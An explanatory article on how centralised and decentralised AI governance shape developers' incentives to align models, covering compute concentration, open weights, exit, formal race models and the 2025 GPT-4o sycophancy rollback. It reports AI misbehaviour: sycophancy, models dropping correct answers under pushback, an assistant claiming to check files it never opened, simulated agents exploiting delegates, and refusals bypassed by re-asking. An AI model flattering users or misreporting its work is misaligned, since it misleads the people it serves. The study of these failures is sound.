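# Decentralised and centralised governance of AI and how each affects the incentive to align it

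## What can be centralised or decentralised in the governance of AI?

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, institutions, company policies and technical controls that determine who may build AI systems, who may run them and how the systems should behave. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

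Under centralised governance of AI, one project or regulator decides for everyone, or everyone follows one set of rules. Under polycentric governance, several decision-making bodies, each with some independence, act under shared or overlapping rules. Supporters of each arrangement believe that it gives developers better reasons to build systems that serve people.

### Alignment, incentives and externalities

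An AI system is aligned if it does what the people it serves and affects would want, and does not pursue other ends. A family having its flat rewired, for example, wants lights that work, but also things nobody would think to write into the contract, such as joints behind the plaster that will not overheat ten years later. An aligned system is like an electrician who attends to all of this. A misaligned system can still pass its tests, just as an electrician who skimps on the joints can still get the lights working. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, which can persist in a system that meets a growing checklist of safety constraints.

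An alignment incentive is anything that makes it worthwhile for a developer to spend money or time on alignment. The electrician has several such reasons to take care. An inspector may fail the work, a court may award damages, and the family may warn its friends and hire somebody else next time. The fear of losing customers is an organic incentive, because it comes from the electrician's own situation rather than from an imposed rule. It depends on exit, the ability of users, customers or members to leave one provider or authority for another. It also depends on the family being able to tell good joints from bad, which is hard when the joints are behind plaster.

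Bad wiring joints can burn down the flat upstairs as well as the family's own. The neighbours did not choose the electrician and saved nothing from the low quote, yet they bear part of the risk. Their risk is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. The family's freedom to change electricians protects the neighbours only if the same carelessness happens to bother the family too. AI produces this kind of externality when, for instance, a model helps an attacker break into the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the model's developer.

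### Four separate questions

People who call AI "centralised" or "decentralised" may mean any of four things: how many developers build the most capable models, how many authorities make the rules, who holds the models and computing power, or who decides which values a model follows. A system can be centralised in one of these respects and decentralised in another.

Development is the most visible of the four. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The dataset behind *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, covers the American developers with the most computing power. It also classes poorer developers as frontier developers if they compete globally on capability, as the leading Chinese laboratories do. Rival laboratories can still depend on one supplier. Most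 of the specialised chips they use for training come from Nvidia, an American company that relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. According to MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026), analysts expect Nvidia to bring TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, roughly 22% of its revenue. A long stoppage at TSMC's factories would hold back rival laboratories at the same time. The factories are therefore close to a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it, although chips already in data centres would keep running.

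Rule-making can be decentralised even when development is centralised. If one company offered the only frontier model in the world and sold it in Europe, the United States and China, it would still face three authorities that understood its product differently. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces such differences to the older technologies with which lawmakers compare AI. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers by how they are used, much as product-safety law does. American debates have treated the same models as general-purpose technologies that need oversight sector by sector, as critical infrastructure that needs testing before deployment, and as platforms that raise questions of competition. Chinese policy treats AI partly as a strategic industry and partly as a channel for content.

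The three scholars regard the result as an incoherent patchwork and would replace it with a federal design in which people, states, enterprises and AI systems check one another. Governance by authorities that ignore one another is dispersed but not polycentric, because polycentric governance requires shared or overlapping rules.

Possession covers two assets. One is the model itself, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. A developer can keep the file private and let customers use the model only through an interface it controls, or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 this way, which dispersed possession of a model whose development was centralised. One company chose the training data and methods, and copies may now be on any number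 of private machines.

The other asset is computing power, often called compute, which often belongs to someone other than its user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore supplies Anthropic with compute while competing with it through its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Counting laboratories alone would miss this dependence. Some groups try to avoid it by training a model across machines that belong to many small owners.

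Values are the least visible of the four. A developer uses written guidelines, and training that gives the model a consistent character, to shape how it treats a contested moral question or how hard it pushes a user towards healthier habits. But one company can serve many customised versions of a model. A school, a hospital and a religious community may all use the same weights in the same data centre, while each sets different aims for the model within the company's limits. Possession is then centralised, but the choice of values is partly decentralised. Laukkonen, Krier and their co-authors, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, favour this kind of customisation. They distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that somebody else has set on the user's behalf, and regard the second as paternalism even when the goals are good.

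However, the company can withdraw its permission for this kind of customisation. Possession can also be decentralised while the choice of values remains centralised. If a million people download an open-weight model and leave its default behaviour unchanged, each has a copy, but one developer has chosen the values for all of them.

### The case for dispersal and the replies to it

Advocates of decentralisation argue that competition gives developers an incentive to align their systems. Where several developers offer comparable systems, a developer whose model deceives its users or mishandles their files loses them to a rival, even if no regulator has noticed, defined and proved the fault. Each developer therefore has an incentive to learn what people want from its systems before its competitors do. If only one system is permitted, its users cannot switch. Its alignment then depends on the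 skill and good intentions of whoever runs it, and on overseers who have no second system to compare it with.

On this view, centralisation also concentrates risk. If one developer among several makes a mistake in training, its own users suffer most and the other developers can learn from it. In a single worldwide project, the same mistake affects everybody, as does a decision by the project's leaders to use the system for their own ends. Laukkonen and colleagues extend the point to values, and want many legitimate centres of oversight "rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint".

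This can work without benevolent companies, but it requires customers who can recognise bad behaviour and are harmed by it themselves, and a rival good enough to be worth switching to. Most of the dispute is about how often those conditions hold for the faults that matter most.

Critics of decentralisation argue that many actors fail to coordinate. The gravest harms people fear from AI would be externalities. A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, while a disaster would fall on everyone, so each developer has too little reason to be careful. Rivalry can make this worse, because a company that slows down to test its model may lose customers to one that does not. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety effort or standards because the others do. Advocates hope for a race to the top, in which each party raises its effort or standards to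 match the others or look better than them.

The coordination problem is especially acute for open-weight models. Suppose that ten developers each hold a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and that nine keep the weights private but the tenth publishes them. The caution of the nine then achieves little beyond a delay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why nobody can reverse the release. Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo it. In the institute's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals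 by asking again a few times. The study also describes benefits of open-weight models, including private hosting, lower cost and safety research that needs access to the weights.

The other reply is that power concentrates anyway. Frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips, which few companies can afford and even fewer can make. Forbidding a single project may therefore produce a handful of large companies with the same suppliers, so power may be dispersed mainly in name. Supporters of decentralised AI concede much of this. An October 2026 report by the Decentralization Research Center, which draws on thirty-six interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. It also finds working alternatives everywhere else, and argues that they do not need to match the frontier to be useful.

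That may well be true of a local health service or a data cooperative. But it helps less with the incentive to align the most capable systems, since a frontier developer loses nothing to an alternative its customers would not accept as a substitute. The center itself found that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems.

Both replies can be right if they describe different parts of the system. They seem to conflict because a few powerful actors should find it easier to agree on safety than a crowd would. But five developers are enough for a race, and all five can depend on one chip manufacturer. That dependence might help with coordination, because a government able to set conditions on the supply of chips could influence every developer at once. It would also give that government the kind of power that advocates of dispersal fear.

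A person can favour centralisation on some of the four questions and decentralisation on others. The argument from exit supports having several developers but has little bearing on the number of regulators, so someone could consistently want competing laboratories under one safety authority. Proposals for a single international project would centralise development as well.

### How concentrated each is at the end of 2026

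A small group controls frontier AI development. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of computing power for the five American developers with the most. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the peak speed of a developer's chips.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
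| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The list would be longer if it included the leading Chinese laboratories. No developer on it dominates, and Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

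Rule-making is decentralised and so far limited. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of them into law.

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use, and the concentration is increasing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the capacity that the major chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site. Google was the second-largest supplier, and Epoch AI attributes its position as the largest owner of computing power to the chips it designs itself. TSMC had 75% of the contract chip-making market in the third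 quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. That market includes chips for phones and other products, so the figure is only a rough guide to TSMC's share of AI chips.

Possession of the models themselves is more dispersed, though open-weight models match the best closed ones only after a delay. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. AISI measured a lag in cyber capabilities of four to seven months for models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a later finding of six to seven months. A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when the best closed models have just improved sharply. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly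 less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

There is no comparable index of how centralised the values of AI systems are, and the best available proxy is how many users each company has. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around one billion users, and those who never change a setting get the defaults the company chose.

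## How could competition and the freedom to leave make developers align their systems?

Users who dislike a chatbot's behaviour can change its settings, complain, or take their money elsewhere. The case for organic incentives rests mostly on the last option, because the developer loses money when users leave, even if nobody at the company reads their complaints.

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to a million subscribers at $20 a month, and the assistant sometimes claims to have checked a file it never opened. If a tenth of the subscribers notice and half of those leave, the company loses 50,000 subscribers and $1 million a month. That loss gives it a reason to fix the fault, but the strength of the reason depends on how many subscribers notice and how many of those leave. If only one in a hundred notices and half of those leave, the fault costs $100,000 a month, and the company may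 well decide not to fix it.

Competitors can raise both the fraction of subscribers who notice a fault and the fraction who leave over it. A rival with a more honest assistant gains by publishing a comparison, which alerts subscribers to a fault they had missed, and its own product gives them an alternative. Competition can also reward a good record. A hospital cannot test every behaviour it cares about before it buys an assistant, so it may pay more to a developer that has gone years without a scandal, which gives that developer more to lose from one.

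Each of these steps can fail, and the company may also find it easy to replace the people who leave. Two formal models from October 2026 help show when such incentives work and how strong they are.

### How a group can outgrow the threat of exit

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model people who hand decisions to somebody else in order to share a cost, as farmers might when they run an irrigation system together. Each group has a centre, who decides for everyone, and delegates, who have given up control. The symbols are as follows:

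- m is the number of members, including the centre.
- F is a fixed cost that the group pays in every round and shares equally, so each member pays F/m.
- ℓ is a delegate's private loss, in every round, from no longer being in charge.
- d is what the centre takes from a delegate in each round if it exploits that delegate.
- L is the number of rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave.
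- α is the probability that an exploited delegate finds out and leaves at the next opportunity.
- δ is the probability that the interaction continues after any given round, so a payoff ten rounds away counts for δ¹⁰ of its face value.

A centre that exploits one delegate from the start of a lock-in period collects d per round for up to L rounds. Its expected total gain is d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ), which allows for the chance that the interaction ends early.

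If the delegate then leaves, one fewer person shares the fixed cost. The centre's own share rises from F/m to F/(m − 1), an increase of F/[m(m − 1)], and the centre pays this in every later round. The expected loss is therefore αδᴸF/[m(m − 1)(1 − δ)]. Exploitation does not pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to:

m(m − 1) ≤ αFδᴸ / [d(1 − δᴸ)]

Group size appears on the left because the larger the group, the less each member matters to the centre. The centre's share of the cost doubles when one of two members leaves, but rises by about 1% when one of a hundred leaves.

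In the paper's worked example, F = 1, ℓ = 3/5, d = 2/5, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1, so every exploited delegate finds out and leaves. The right-hand side of the condition is about 48.5. A group of seven satisfies the condition because 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not because 8 × 7 = 56. The centre of a group of seven would gain about 1.96 by exploiting one delegate and lose about 2.26 later. In a group of eight, the gain is the same but the loss is only about 1.70.

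A group must also have at least three members to be worth joining. A person acting alone loses 1 in each round. A delegate in a group of two loses a 0.5 share of that plus the private loss of 0.6, or 1.1 in total, while a delegate in a group of three loses about 0.93. Groups of three to seven are therefore both worth joining and small enough for the threat of exit to work. Thirty people could form between five and ten such groups, but if they formed a single group, its centre would be free to exploit them.

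The size of the largest accountable group depends heavily on how easily members can detect exploitation and leave. The maximum is five members if α falls to 0.5, and four if it falls to 0.25. If α is zero, the option to leave protects nobody. A lock-in of one round raises the maximum to 16, and a lock-in of twenty rounds lowers it to three.

In this model, a member is valuable to the centre only because they share the fixed cost, and the saving from each extra member shrinks as the group grows. A subscriber who pays an AI company $20 a month is worth $20 a month however many others there are. If that constant replaces the shrinking saving, group size drops out of the condition altogether, so a company with a billion users need not be about a hundred million times too large. The chance of detection, the length of the lock-in and the profit from exploitation do carry over to AI companies.

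The condition also concerns one member leaving on its own, but a fault in a widely used AI model can give many customers a reason to leave at once. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accept that collective exit, reputation, audits or legal penalties could keep larger groups accountable.

### Replaceable members

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a delegate who leaves. The authors relaxed this assumption in ten simulations, each with thirty AI agents running on a language model called GPT-6 Luna. They instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff. Five simulations began with all thirty agents in one group, with a randomly chosen agent as its centre. The other five began with every agent independent and free to volunteer as a centre.

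Each simulation lasted for twenty periods of five rounds. Delegates always found out if they had been exploited, and the rules then forced them to leave at the end of the period. But their old centre could recruit other agents, and those who had left could later become eligible to rejoin.

| Outcome | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
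| Delegate-rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A delegate-round is one delegate in one round. The centres' share can exceed 100% because exploitation may take more from delegates than the delegates save by sharing costs. After a centralised start, the delegates as a group ended up worse off than if they had all stayed independent.

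Several centres emerged in every simulation, including those that began with one. Groups grew, in some cases to fourteen members, then lost exploited delegates and filled up again, rather than settling into stable groups of three to seven. Delegates did somewhat better when the simulation started decentralised, although five runs of each kind are too few to give a reliable estimate of the difference. Even with a decentralised start, the centres kept more than nine-tenths of the gains.

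The replacement of members who leave explains much of this. The expected loss of 2.26 in a group of seven assumes that the centre bears a higher share of the cost for the rest of the interaction. If a newcomer replaces the departed member after one period of five rounds, the loss shrinks to about 0.11, while the gain stays at 1.96. Guaranteed detection and compulsory exit would then barely deter the centre.

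A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, was also given the same 1,988 decisions about exploitation that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. In the 440 cases where only Sol did so, Luna's written explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's mostly concerned the newcomers and returning members who would replace them. The paper notes that such explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol's are closer to the arithmetic of a group that can replace the members it loses.

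A fast-growing AI company is in a similar position. If new subscribers sign up faster than dissatisfied ones cancel, the cancellations may barely show in its revenue. The threat of customers leaving should be stronger when most potential customers already have a provider, or when people who leave discourage others from joining.

### Competition among the firms that deploy AI

Exploitation in the delegation model is deliberate, whereas many failures of AI systems are accidents that a company could have spent more to prevent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much a profit-seeking company would spend on preventing them. In the paper's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel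 agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

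a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less specific to the firm's work. The number β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates, b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and a covers the costs that more data cannot remove.

Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry, so a cartel of travel agencies would spend less on safety.

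Tsoy's formulas imply that, with N firms, a reduction in a firm's own costs is worth (2 + γ(N − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry. Here γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily customers treat the firms' products as substitutes. For five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3, and if β = 1, each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much effective safety data as the cartel would choose.

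That may still not be enough for the public. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises industry profit plus consumers' benefit from the products. In the example, competition between five firms produces a level about 3% below this, while competition between ten firms produces a level above it. The calculation leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents.

The effect of competition on safety depends on the number of firms. Each additional firm reduces the others' sales and profits, and so reduces their return on preventing accidents. When there are few firms, an extra competitor can lower the total amount of safety training. The total rises again when there are many firms, because the provider has more customers who benefit from its own training.

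The provider's incentive is weaker because its training benefits every firm, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, bargaining gives the provider half of what each firm gains, and ρ = 0.5. As long as the firms also do some training, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The firms make up the difference, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. They would all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

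Frontier developers are in the position of the provider in Tsoy's model. Tsoy sketches a version with several competing providers and finds that competition lowers their fees but does not change the amount of safety training. A firm that can switch providers can demand a lower price, but an extra unit of safety still saves it the same amount. The model is therefore a better argument for competition among the businesses that deploy AI than for competition among the laboratories that build it.

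Tsoy analyses only everyday errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can learn the cost of bad legal advice from a run of small incidents, but nobody can learn how much harm a catastrophe would do that way, and much of that harm would fall on third parties. The model also assumes that no firm gains a large enough advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of the market.

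### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Both models assume that the customer dislikes the fault. Sycophancy is a good test of that assumption because it is a pleasant fault.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users, AI experts and former executives soon criticised the update, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

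Advocates of organic incentives can fairly claim this as a success, since OpenAI reversed a fault in its main product within days and its account mentions no order from a regulator. It is less clear that the cause was what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, which means leaving, rather than voice, which means complaining in order to change things. OpenAI describes monitoring feedback and early usage, but gives no figure for customers who left. A company may listen to complaints only because it fears losing customers, but this episode doesn't show whether that is so.

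The events before the release are more troubling for the argument. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

User approval had also helped to create the fault. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings contributed to the problem that their complaints later exposed,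 probably because a single flattering answer is agreeable and the pattern becomes obvious only to people who see many of them.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers within days. The users were not asking for flattery, since they were defending GPT-4o as it was without the April update, and some simply wanted a tool they had built their work around. But the protest shows that a developer can face commercial pressure to keep a model people are attached to, whether or not its replacement is better aligned.

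### What people prefer when they can compare

Experiments suggest that the early test users of GPT-4o were typical. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants in one read an AI response to somebody else's dispute and imagined that the dispute was their own, while those in the other discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. In both, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again. Those who had discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model were also more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

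However, the comparison somewhat favoured flattery, because the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic model in the live experiment to treat the participant's actions as unjustified. A preference for agreement over condemnation doesn't show that people also prefer agreement to balanced advice.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic system. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

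The preference did not obviously fade with longer use. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants with the sycophantic system felt increasingly understood by it. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than participants with the neutral system (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users would find it hard to trace this drawback to a chatbot, because it is small, spread over three weeks and felt in conversations with other people.

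People seem to reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline got no added instructions. They first tested how often each version answered accurately when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

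About 400 people then used the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. These results suggest that a developer would gain little by making its model more flattering than the baseline, and would lose approval by making it much more accurate under pressure. Competition for approval would then tend to keep models near the baseline, which already gives in to pressure too often.

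None of these experiments measured cancellations or payments, and people's ratings after a short conversation may poorly predict which subscription they keep for years. The 45.4% of people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment who chose the neutral or challenging system are also a sizeable market. If several developers compete, one can serve people who want candour, whereas a single provider with one default might not. But the people who would benefit most from candour may be the least likely to choose it.

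### Noticing a fault and being able to leave

Users are unlikely to leave a sycophantic model if they enjoy it more and mistake its sycophancy for objectivity. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or free from bias about as often as they described the other model that way. Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a known right answer, so neither the user nor the developer can easily tell from one conversation whether the model is being honest or merely kind.

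Other faults, such as a wrong answer in mathematics, are easier to catch because users can check for them, although not everyone will. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A user who had pushed for the wrong answer would have little reason to check it.

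If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer cannot charge more or win customers for its care, so reputation gives it no incentive to take care. Independent measurement can help. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Published comparisons could let buyers see differences between models that they could not see in a single conversation. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to test one another's models. Cheng and colleagues think that people may like flattery less once they recognise it, but their experiments did not test this.

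Tsoy gives two reasons why business customers may find it hard to switch providers, both from economic theory rather than from measurements of the AI market. A firm may have built software around one provider's model, and a rival provider may lack the computing capacity to take on a new client cheaply. Individuals can also find it hard to leave. Some people became attached to GPT-4o, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations is probably harder to give up than one that does not.

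The effect of this friction differs between the two formal models. In the delegation model, a longer lock-in always makes exploitation more tempting. In Tsoy's version with several providers, some friction is necessary, because without it the providers would undercut one another until none earned anything from serving its customers. They would then have no profits to spend on safety and little to lose when a customer left. Organic incentives therefore seem strongest in a market where customers are worth keeping and can leave with moderate difficulty.

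To leave a developer whose AI serves them badly, customers must notice the problem and be able to switch, and businesses and individuals each tend to lack one of these abilities. A bank that uses AI to process loan applications can record every output, run the same cases through a rival model and count the errors, but it may need months to rebuild its systems around a new supplier. Someone who asks a chatbot for marriage advice can switch to a competitor in minutes, but may never learn that the advice was bad.

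## Why can competition weaken safety when the harm falls on everyone?

The threat of losing customers does little to prevent harm to people who are not customers. But some of the gravest harms people fear from AI, such as losing control of a very capable system, would also hurt the developer responsible, so the developer has its own reason to be careful. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to work out when that reason is strong enough to stop a developer from cutting corners on safety to stay ahead.

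### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early formal version of this argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

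A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

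s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this number exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, and so does doubling the enmity. A larger μ raises safety, because it means that skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

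| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two. Knowing about capabilities also increases the danger, because teams can then tell when they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the leading team bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous however capable both teams are.

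More teams can also make the race safer, but only under a narrow range of the model's conditions. If teams know only their own capability, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. This result would support dispersal only if frontier developers know little about one another's progress and gain little by skimping on safety.

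In this model, a builder that causes a disaster suffers as much as anyone else, but it still cuts corners because it dislikes losing. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the first AI settles the outcome for everyone and that each team chooses its level of safety once, without being able to react to the others.

### What a lab needs in return for a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates labs' wish to win from their failure to count harm to others, and quantifies each. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the share for safety and asks how much each lab would put into capability research, which determines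 how fast it gets through the period.

Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. But the lab also spends longer at each level, and a dangerous system stays dangerous while it is in use. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. The other symbols are as follows:

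- V is the value of a month. If V is 1%, another month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, where a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- B is what each lab is worth at the end of the period if no catastrophe happens.
- Π is the value of commercial leadership, a prize that one lab wins.
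- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + NB).
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to timing. A one-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

(In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

If one of N equally advanced labs delays by a month, it removes only V/N, because its own research produces 1/N of the industry's hazard. The lab loses r because its payoff comes later. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 1/N by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that reduction by Π gives the expected loss, and dividing by the lab's expected stake, (Π + NB)/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.

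The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A rule that delays all the labs together removes the full V from the hazard that each of them faces. Nobody gains or loses ground, so the prize drops out of the calculation. The labs as a group would accept the delay if

V ≥ r

Gan's main example has N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Then Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it removes at least the sum of these, about 8.3% of cumulative hazard, while under a common rule 0.25% is enough. All three labs would therefore welcome a delay that removes between 0.25% and 8.3% if they took it together, but each would refuse it alone.

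The hazard externality, meaning each lab's failure to count the risk it imposes on the others, accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the 8.3% threshold, while the prize accounts for 7.5. But the two effects multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research and still competed for the prize, its threshold would fall from 8.3% to 2.75%.

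### What the calibrated model predicts

Gan solved the model for several arrangements. The common rule in the table sets the research share that maximises the labs' joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
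| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
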